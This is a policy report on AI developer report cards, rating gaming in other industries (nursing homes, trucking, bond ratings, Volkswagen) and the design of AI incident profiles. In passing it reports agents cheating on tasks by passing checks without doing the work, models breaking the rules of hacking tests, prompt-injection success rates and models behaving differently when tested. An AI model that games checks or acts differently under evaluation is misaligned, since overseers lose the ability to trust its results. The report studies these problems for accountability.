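| Google DeepMind, version 2 to 3 | A danger limit for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same limit without a number |
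| Google DeepMind, version 2 to 3 | Names three councils that oversee safety | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3 | Would pause even if competitors did not | No such promise |

These changes lowered xAI's and Google DeepMind's scores on several criteria, so detailed grading can detect a retreat that companies would leave out of a press release. Anthropic published the third version of its framework in February 2026, too late for the study, so its 34% score applies to a version no longer in force.

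A company can sometimes weaken a promise without making its policy worse. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may find it chose its original limits badly, and they credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed limits could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

But if every company measures its own risk against its competitors', one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but neither has promised to stop first. Their condition is that well-resourced competitors in several countries stop at the same time, under terms everyone can verify.

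### Counting what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades companies on a narrower question, how much they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources.

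The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored 14. Because every indicator counts equally, a company that does not disclose how much water it used in training loses as many points as one that does not disclose security incidents. IBM's score shows that it is open, but an open company can still have an unsafe model.

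The average had been 58 in 2024. The drop may partly reflect changes to the indicators, since only nine stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, revealed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

This card is the only one with a published measure of agreement between scorers. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4%. If they had awarded points at random at about the same rate, they would have agreed on roughly 57%. Yes-or-no questions about what a document contains are probably easier to agree on than a letter grade for governance.

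Missed information and companies' replies also affected the scores. For the six companies that did not write reports, an AI agent found information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. All 13 companies could then respond to their draft scores, and the final scores averaged 9.7 points higher than the drafts. A company that doesn't respond may therefore score lower than an equally open one that does.

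### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker uses tests instead of documents. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, for instance by passing a check without doing the work. Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

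Small differences are harder to interpret. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would have far more trouble with the first model.

The ranking also changes with the test. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agents read, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, compared with 94.3% against an Nvidia model. Nvidia's model did badly even though the company had helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks.

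Low rates on one set of tasks do not show that a company has solved the problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the UK AI Security Institute's study broke the rules of its hacking tests. The study used different tasks and older models, so its results are compatible with the low rates.

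### Where the cards disagree

Five companies appear on all three of the cards that grade companies. The table gives their order among themselves.

| Company | Future of Life Institute | Safety frameworks study | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The three cards' agreement on the highest- and lowest-ranked companies is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three rely heavily on the same public documents. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of the evidence, from SaferAI. Agreement among three independent investigations of what happens inside the companies would be much stronger support.

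Meta ranked just ahead of Google DeepMind in the frameworks study because Meta's document described specific threats and made firmer promises about monitoring. The institute's reviewers rated Google DeepMind higher on frameworks, even though they used SaferAI's indicators. The reviewers read newer documents and applied their own judgment, and either could explain the difference.

The choice of scale also affects how good a company looks. Anthropic's framework got 34% from SaferAI and a B- from the institute's panel. A customer might think the framework was very poor after seeing only the first grade, or fairly good after seeing only the second.

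Test results can differ from all of these grades because each result describes one model in chosen situations. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of Gray Swan's runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google's grades cover both models.

### Good practice that nobody publishes

A company with a low grade can object that its published documents understate what it does. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong internal practices and sparse documents could score lower than one with weaker practices that documents them clearly. California fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which may encourage them to write sparse ones.

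They reply that a framework exists to let outsiders hold the company to account, and that outsiders can't check practices they can't see. They therefore read a low score as a sign that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair judgment of the document, but it doesn't show how safe the company is.

A company's public documents can also make it look better than it is. xAI had promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Even an honest company may not know its own weaknesses. A report card based on public documents could not have revealed the monitoring gap that METR found inside Anthropic.

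Some reasons for not taking part are less persuasive. One company told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

### Whether a grade changed what a company did

The best evidence that report cards affect companies comes from the transparency index. After a first edition in 2023, the second edition invited companies to submit their own reports. The companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that appeared in both editions published some. Much of this information appeared in documents written for the index, so the index almost certainly caused some of the disclosures. But the invitation to submit a report may have mattered more than low scores in the first edition.

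The effect also faded, as the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the middle.

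Evidence that grades improve safety itself is much weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and cited their growing participation. But answering a survey is a small step, and the institute has an interest in believing that its index works. Four of the companies it grades have weakened their promises to pause. The grades did not prevent this, though the companies might have weakened their promises further without the publicity.

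Researchers could test more directly whether the transparency index influences companies. The 13 companies in the index missed about 770 points between them in 2025. The researchers could publish a random half of each company's failures immediately and hold back the rest until the next edition. If companies fixed more of the published failures, publicity would be the likely reason. The trial would compare hundreds of individual failures instead of 13 companies, though it would measure openness, not safety.

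## How firms game ratings, and what has reduced it

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programs, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. For years, a home could add up to two stars with figures it reported itself. AI developers also write most of the records about themselves, so nursing homes are a close precedent for how such records become unreliable.

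### Inflated self-reports

A nursing home's rating starts with the stars that inspectors give it. Under the original rules, CMS then adjusted that rating using two sets of figures reported by the home, one on staffing and one on quality of care. It added a star for each set that earned five stars and subtracted a star for each that earned one.

*Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) found that nursing homes with more stars had higher profits. Among 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013, those with five stars overall made an average profit of $16.88 per resident per day, compared with $10.44 for those with three. For a home with 87 residents, the difference is about $204,000 a year, though good homes may also have been more profitable for reasons other than their ratings.

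The share of homes with four or five stars overall rose from 35% to 55% in those years, while inspectors' ratings did not improve. That contrast proves little because CMS grades inspections on a curve, so the share of homes at each level would stay about the same even if every home improved. Complaints to the state are better evidence, and the table shows the average number per home.

| Stars from inspectors | Three stars overall | Four stars overall | Five stars overall |
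|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 6.7 (only four homes) | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Among homes with five stars overall, those with three stars from inspectors drew 4.1 complaints per home, and those with five from inspectors drew 2.4. For homes with three stars from inspectors, adding stars through self-reports made no statistically significant difference to complaints. But among homes with four stars from inspectors, those that reached five through self-reports had significantly fewer complaints than the rest. The counts aren't adjusted for the number of residents, so large homes look worse than they should.

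Han and colleagues flagged about 6% of 3,033 suspect yearly records as probably inflated, or 12.5% with a looser statistical cutoff. They flagged a home when its rating was higher than its size, ownership and similar traits could explain, so some flagged homes may really have been good.

*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), provides more direct evidence. It compared Medicare's hospital bills with the homes' own reports for the year to June 2023. The bills showed 42,236 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury, and the homes had failed to report 18,369 of them.

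Nursing homes that published the lowest fall rates (2% of long-term residents or less) had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that investigators found. Homes that published rates of 5% or more had left out about a third. If two homes left out falls at those rates, and 6% of residents at each had a serious fall, they would publish rates of about 2% and 4%. One five-star home in New York had reported only three of its 13 serious falls, and its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

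HHS OIG did not establish why homes left falls out of their reports. They omitted 54% of falls by short-stay residents and 27% of those by long-stay residents. This could reflect carelessness as much as concealment, since staff may not update the file of someone who leaves for the hospital and never returns. HHS OIG recommended that CMS make the reports more accurate, for example by comparing them with hospital bills, as HHS OIG did. CMS agreed and plans to include data from the bills in its published fall rates, but HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations as unimplemented.

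CMS has already replaced self-reported staffing figures with payroll records in its nursing home ratings. Homes used to report their staffing for a short period around the yearly inspection, and officials rarely checked the figures, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). CMS began collecting daily payroll records in 2016 and started using them in the ratings in April 2018. The McKnight's article *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that, in a study of 15,399 homes, 70% had reported more staff under the old system than their payrolls showed.

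Some of those homes may have reported honestly. Staffing rose in the two weeks around an inspection and then fell back, so a truthful figure for those weeks would overstate staffing for the rest of the year. Payroll records also miss some hours worked by salaried staff. Still, with the new records in use, 1,387 of 15,616 homes had the lowest staffing rating by July 2018 because they had too few registered nurses or could not supply reliable data, McKnight's reported.

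Ratings based on payroll data can still mislead if they leave some of it out. Since 2022 the ratings have included staff turnover, but CMS ignores anyone who works fewer than 120 hours in their first 90 days. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* (Petterson, Winter and colleagues, 2026) found that this excludes 45% of new hires. Counting everyone left only 30% of homes in the same tenth of the turnover ranking. The paper did not find that homes were exploiting the gap, and the fuller measure was no better at predicting the quality of care.

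AI developers could under-report incidents as nursing homes under-report falls, though this is an inference and not a documented practice among developers. The nursing home cases suggest checking developers' reports against records kept for another purpose. In those cases, the records were hospitals' Medicare bills and the homes' payrolls, both kept for payment. For AI agents, invoices and computing bills could help check claimed hours of use, and customers' refund requests could point to unreported failures.

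### Moving cases out of the count

CMS also publishes the share of each home's residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which homes sometimes use to sedate people with dementia despite a higher risk of death. The figure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a normal treatment. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) describes a home whose published figure fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years as staff added schizophrenia diagnoses to residents' records. Other homes submitted false corrections to accurate reports they had already sent to CMS.

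Those findings come from 40 inspections that investigators did not select as a representative sample of homes. A study covered by McKnight's found that the share of newly admitted long-stay residents with any of three exempting diagnoses rose only from about 2.2% in 2009 to at most 2.9% by 2018, so the practice may have been concentrated in a minority of homes. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* found that almost a fifth of the exempted drug use had no matching diagnosis in Medicare claims.

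In January 2023, CMS's *Updates to the Nursing Home Care Compare Website* announced audits of schizophrenia diagnoses in nursing homes. A home that fails an audit gets one star for quality measures for six months, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Shares Additional Information on Schizophrenia Audits*. It is unclear how much the audits have reduced false diagnoses. In March 2026, HHS OIG was still urging CMS to use its data more to find suspicious homes.

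AI developers could do something similar by classifying a failure as a test, a customer's mistake or a research accident. This is also an inference. The three state laws exclude deception in a test designed to produce it, so a developer has a reason to describe its tests broadly. A profile could show how many events the company excluded and on what grounds, and an auditor could check a random sample of the exclusions.

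### Shedding a record

A trucking company with a bad record can close and reopen under a new name and registration number, often with the same trucks and drivers. Regulators call such firms chameleon carriers. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) looked for new applicants whose registration details matched those of an older company that had a motive to disappear, such as a history of violations. It found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these, 18% had severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

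The threefold difference may overstate the danger per mile. A chameleon carrier starts with trucks and customers, so it may drive far more in its first years than a truly new company.

When GAO did its study, the FMCSA screened for chameleons only among bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants. The agency adopted GAO's matching method and in February 2016 extended the screening to all applicants. But in May 2026 the government estimated that fraudulent companies still had several thousand suspicious registration numbers. Applicants had needed only an email address, a name and a physical address to register, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026).

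The new system, Motus, requires applicants to submit a government ID and a face scan. According to FMCSA (2026), a contractor also checks each company's legal name, address, owners and officers, and about 800,000 existing registrants must verify their identity when they first log in. It is too early to know whether chameleon carriers have become rarer. Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026) reports that some legitimate companies had trouble moving their accounts, which left customers unsure whether those companies were allowed to operate.

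An identity check also can't catch a disgraced owner who has a relative apply with a genuine passport. To catch this, officials need to look for signs that the old business is continuing. Bourque's *Chameleon Carriers Undermine Roadway Safety* lists the signs the FMCSA uses, including shared trucks, drivers and addresses, and a new number that appears just after the agency shuts down a company.

Two bills would go further. The SAFE Act would require the FMCSA to study chameleon carriers and test an automated tool for finding them. Lawmakers added it to a House highway bill, which still had to pass both chambers as of June 2026, according to Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Lawmakers attempt to show chameleon carriers' true colors* (2026). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate an invalid registration, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon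 carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*. The DOT's watchdog has already referred cases for prosecution, including some involving reincarnated companies and falsified inspection records, according to Garner-Bunch's *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months* (2026).

A frontier developer could hardly close and reopen unnoticed, because there are so few of them and they need so much hardware. It could more easily move a bad record around within its business, though none of the AI incidents described so far shows a developer doing this deliberately. It could run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with its own profile, or give a model with a poor record a little more training and release it under a new name. It could also have a contractor operate the agents, so that incidents appeared on the contractor's page. This could happen even without bad intent,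 as the Trajectory Labs incident showed.

GAO's method of matching details would suit these cases. An authority could group companies that share owners, staff, hardware or model weights, and show their records together. Any further training changes the exact digital fingerprint of a model's weights, so to trace shared weights the authority would have to require developers to declare which earlier model each new one came from, with penalties for false answers.

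### Choosing the judge

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hires the one whose opinion is most favorable. This can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. If three careful auditors each independently have a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, there is a 66% chance that at least one will miss it, and the company can hire that one.

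Who pays a rater also affects its ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

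A second rating may not help if both agencies compete for the same clients. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) studied securities built from bundles of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When a rival made more lenient assumptions, an agency tended to raise its own ratings above what its model implied. Securities with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one of them.

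The remedies have been disappointing or untested. In 2008 the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even if the issuer then hired another agency. The market for those securities had already collapsed, so the agreement was barely tested. A 2010 federal rule gave other agencies access to the same data as the hired agency so they could publish unsolicited ratings, but few did. The Senate voted that year for a board that would assign agencies to issuers, but Congress ended up ordering only a study of the idea.

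From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois will choose their own auditors. A developer could ask four firms for proposals and sign with the one that planned to ask the fewest questions. This is an inference, because no audits have taken place under the Illinois law. Requiring the developer to list every firm it approached and the scope each proposed would make this kind of shopping for auditors easier to detect, and assigning auditors at random would prevent it.

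### Preparing for the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests, using signs such as the steering wheel's position, and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by driving three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by roughly 5 to 35 times, though both had passed in a laboratory, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it.

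In 2017 the European Union began requiring new car models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. At first, diesel cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Even so, in roadside measurements, diesels approved under the new test have emitted much less than earlier ones. Carmakers also introduced better pollution controls in those years, but the road test gave them a strong reason to make those controls work outside the laboratory.

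AI models may also behave differently when they detect that somebody is testing them.

Developers can also choose which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

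Picking the best-scoring of several versions inflates the score even if the versions are equally good. Suppose chance moves each version's score by about 10 points in either direction (a standard deviation of 10). The best of 27 identical versions would then score about 20 points above its true level on average. In practice the versions differ, so the company also learns which style of answer voters like, whether or not that style is more accurate.

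In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on the leaderboard. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not done what they expected of companies, and they promised to change their rules to prevent such confusion. They disputed much of the *Leaderboard Illusion* analysis, arguing that new votes after a model's release soon remove most of any advantage gained by luck. They also defended private testing, which they said was open to every company.

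Singh and co-authors wanted a limit on the number of private versions a developer can test and a ban on withdrawing scores. Those rules would stop a developer from trying 27 versions and publishing one, which it can do even when the questions are secret. A profile could avoid this problem by listing every version a developer submitted.

### Bunching just above a cutoff

When a grade depends on a cutoff, too many scores often fall just on the better side of it. An unusual number of Los Angeles restaurants scored exactly 90 points, the minimum for an A, which fits Jin and Leslie's suspicion that inspectors were lenient. If owners had instead cleaned just enough to earn an A, there should also be plenty of scores of 91, 92 and 93, because an owner can't control a score to the exact point.

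School exams in New York provide a clearer test of who is responsible. Teachers marked their own school's papers and had to re-mark any that fell just short of a pass. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. The bunching of scores just above the cutoffs disappeared after the state banned re-marking and New York City stopped schools from marking their own exams. Students still had as much reason to want a pass, so the bunching must have come from the teachers.

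For AI, the cutoffs that matter most may be the danger limits in safety frameworks, since a developer's own staff often decide whether a model has crossed one. They might rerun a test when a model scores just over the limit but not when it scores just under it. I know of no documented case of this. An authority could guard against it by requiring developers to fix the number of runs in advance, publish the score as well as the verdict, and have outsiders grade any result close to the limit.

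### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Random assignment of auditors has the strongest evidence, although the Gujarat trial tested it only together with central payment and repeat measurements.

Cross-checks with independent data have repeatedly exposed gaming, in nursing homes as well as the car industry. There is less evidence that they stop it, but some comes from ski resorts. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) found that resorts reported more fresh snow on weekends, when more skiers could come. The exaggeration fell sharply after a phone app let skiers post conditions from the slopes, especially at resorts with good reception.

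Unannounced checks also have experimental support, although it concerns safety more than gaming. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that randomly inspected workplaces in California had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than similar uninspected workplaces. The study did not compare surprise visits with announced ones. Unannounced inspections also need to be hard to predict. Nursing home inspections are officially unannounced, but they come about once a year, and staffing still rises around them.

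Of these four, penalties for false statements have the weakest evidence. Volkswagen sold the cars for about six years even though it already risked large fines under US law. A penalty probably helps most where a cross-check makes discovery likely, as Kaplow and Shavell's rule implies, but none of the cases here separates the effect of the penalty from that of the cross-check.

Other remedies are still proposals or are too new to judge. Motus has operated only since May 2026, and nobody has tried a board that assigns credit raters or a leaderboard that publishes every private score. Linking an AI developer's subsidiaries and renamed models on one page is also untested, but it would cost little. Without it, a company could escape a bad record before any other remedy took effect.

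## Data and scoring rules for an AI developer's profile

A developer's profile needs an identifier that stays the same when the developer changes its name, subsidiaries or models. The financial industry already uses the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that a company keeps when it changes its name. Governments backed it after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and regulators struggled to work out who had dealings with which of its many companies. The identifier's public database also shows which companies own which others. A profile could use this code for companies and add its own code for each model version, linked to the version the developer built it from.

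Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, Google sells them, and Alphabet owns both. Incident reports may name any of the three, so all three names should lead to the same page. If Alphabet sold the business, past incidents should appear on both the old owner's page and the new owner's, because the old owner made the decisions that preceded them and the new one would have the staff and the models.

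### What to record about each incident

Two detailed proposals list what an incident report should contain. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, lists 29 items and makes seven of them compulsory. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a list for compulsory reporting. The table compares both with the four items that California's form must include, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

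| Field | OECD | Dixon and Frase | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Optional | Included | Not listed |
| Model version | Optional | Included, in a model card | Not listed |
| Severity | Compulsory, five levels | Seven factors, no scale | Reasons the event meets the legal definition |
| Cause | Compulsory | Included, with technical and other causes separate | Not listed |
| Who detected it | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
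| Date of event | Optional | Start and end | Compulsory |
| Date of detection | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Correction | Optional | Included | Not listed |
| Exposure | Optional, as four levels of deployment | Not listed | Not listed |

California's fourth item is whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

The OECD form would accept a report without the developer's name or the date. That makes sense for a form open to anyone, because a victim may not know who built the system, but nobody could place such a report on a company's page. Dixon and Frase include "exposed population size", but they mean the number of people harmed, not the amount of activity.

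An incident report needs more than the model's name. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. These had between four and about 20 compulsory fields, and most collected only the model's name or left further details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. The last detail matters because if Claude deletes files while running inside another company's coding tool, the tool may be at fault.

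The missing detection date is the most surprising gap. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the form doesn't have to ask for the date of discovery. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach after a three-month delay, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it. A detection date would separate the time a developer took to notice an incident, which reflects how well it monitors its systems, from the time it then took to report it, which reflects how candid it is.

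Who detected an incident also matters, because if customers find most of a developer's incidents, its monitoring is probably missing many others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

The OECD's five severity levels run from "hazard" to "disaster" and mix actual harm with potential harm. A near miss that could have killed hundreds of people would be a "serious hazard", one level below an "incident" that cost a customer $100. A profile should rate the actual harm and the worst plausible harm separately. The MIT AI Incident Tracker already separates direct, indirect and inferred severity, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). The tracker's ratings show only which harm is worse, not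 by how much, so two incidents rated 2 don't add up to one rated 4.

Developers have more reason to misreport an incident's cause than any other field. Under California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so a developer gains by blaming the other software. Each entry should state who determined the cause and on what evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a good rule that coders must support every label with words quoted from a source and enter "unknown" if no source supports one.

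The correction status should show whether the developer has only announced a fix or an outsider has tested it, and whether the failure came back.

Sidhu and colleagues list the definition of a single incident as an unsolved problem. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent delete files at 40 companies in a week. A workable rule is to count one incident for each cause, list the affected companies under it, and open a new incident if the failure returns after the developer says it has fixed it. Counting 40 incidents would exaggerate how often the developer makes mistakes, but the record still needs to include the 40 companies to show how much damage the mistake did.

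### Who reports, and for what purpose

A list of fields doesn't settle who must fill them in. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- whether its goal is to learn from failures or to hold companies accountable
- who submits and who receives reports
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
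- whether it covers only harm, or also near misses and the conditions that lead to them
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who learns the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

A review of nine safety-critical industries found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require opposite rules on punishment and anonymity. A public profile serves accountability, so it should use compulsory reports that name the company. Near misses would mostly go to a separate, confidential system.

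A confidential reporting system for AI developers may attract few reports. American aviation's system has received more than two million since 1975, but when US railroads copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to take part, because AI developers compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run a scheme.

The evidence for compulsory reporting is stronger, though it comes from another field. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. The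 exception for some tests in the state AI laws could become a similar loophole.

Each entry should also name the law under which the developer reported. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A developer that operates mainly in countries without such arrangements could have a short record for that reason alone.

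### Measuring exposure

AI has no obvious equivalent of miles driven, and each candidate misleads in its own way.

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Users | A person who asks one question counts the same as a company running 500 agents |
| Queries | One query may take a second, while another starts a day's work |
| Tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes | A model that uses twice as many tokens for the same task looks half as dangerous |
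| Agent hours | A faster agent does more work in an hour, and so has more chances to do damage |
| Internal computing | More efficient chips or software look like less activity |

Agent hours seem the best starting point for measuring the use of agents, provided developers report them separately by what the agent has permission to do. An hour of reading documents carries much less risk than an hour with permission to change a hospital's records. For ordinary chatbots, counting queries would be enough.

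Developers have published usage figures mainly to advertise their growth. In July 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, and in October 2025, Google said it processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Readers can't compare the two figures, and neither shows how much of the activity involved agents. No frontier developer appears to publish agent hours regularly.

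Some proposals would still leave independent experts unable to calculate a developer's incident rate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending reports of incidents and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts, but usage statistics only to governments. The experts would then know how many incidents a developer had, but not how much its systems were used.

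Internal use is harder still to measure, because no customer pays for it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that developers disclose what share of the computing they use to run models internally goes to models with privileged jobs, such as AI research or maintaining infrastructure. They would also say whether these models usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a human steering them. Both facts would help readers judge the risk, but readers can't calculate a rate from a share without knowing the total. A regulator would need the total, at least in confidence.

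The profile should show internal and external incident rates separately. Suppose a developer has five incidents in 100,000 hours of internal use and five in 10 million hours of customer use. Its combined rate is about one per million hours, but its internal rate is 50 per million.

An exact incident rate can also reveal the total hours that a developer wanted to keep secret. A reader who sees six incidents and a rate of 0.6 per million hours can calculate that the total is 10 million hours. A regulator that agreed to protect the total could publish a range for the rate, such as 0.5 to 1 per million hours.

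Even the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know its exposure. Hugging Face shows how often people download a model, but one download may serve nobody or a million customers. Cloud companies that host the models could report hours of use, though this would miss anyone who runs a model on their own machines. The safest rule is to calculate a rate only where the incidents and the exposure cover the same activity. If a developer's model causes four incidents in 2 million hours on its own service and six on other people's computers, its rate is two per million hours, not the five that counting all ten incidents would give. The page should list the other six beside that rate, and say whether whoever ran the model had altered it or removed its safeguards.

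### Three developers, one of them with no incidents

The simplest score for a developer is its number of incidents divided by its exposure. In an invented example, developer A has two incidents in 1 million agent hours, B has six in 10 million, and C has none in 200,000. Their raw rates are 2.0, 0.6 and 0 incidents per million agent hours, so C has the best score even though it has the least exposure.

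However, C has hardly been tested. A developer with a true rate of one incident per unit would have an 82% chance of having no incidents in 0.2 units. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls each developer's rate towards the average, most strongly for those with the least data.

The calculation starts with a prior, a description of which rates are plausible before anyone looks at a company's own record. A common choice for rates is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, called shape and rate. With both set to 2, the average is one incident per unit, and the effect is the same as adding two incidents and two units of exposure to every company's record:

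estimated rate = (incidents + 2) / (exposure + 2)

For A, this gives (2 + 2) / (1 + 2), or 1.33. The table's last column shows the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, if the prior is right and incidents occur independently.

| Developer | Incidents | Exposure | Raw rate | Weight on its own record | Estimated rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.36–2.92 |
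| B | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.29–1.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.11–2.53 |

B now looks safest, although it has the most incidents, and C is close to average because the profile has almost no data on it. The ranges overlap so much that a ranking would still mislead. On these assumptions, there is an 84% chance that A's true rate is higher than B's, but a 42% chance that C's is lower than B's, so listing B ahead of C would suggest more certainty than the data support.

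The result also depends on how strong the prior is. If the prior added only 0.3 incidents and 0.3 units, C's estimate would be 0.60 and B's 0.61, and C would again look safest. The trucking agency could estimate the right strength from thousands of companies, but ten AI developers provide too little data, so an authority has to choose the strength itself. It should publish its choice before it sees the year's incidents, and show how other reasonable choices would change the results.

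C could fairly complain that it gets a near-average score despite a clean record. A data sufficiency rule would be kinder and simpler. Below one unit of exposure, the page would list C's record and say that C has had too little activity to rate. As with trucks, the minimum should apply to exposure rather than incidents.

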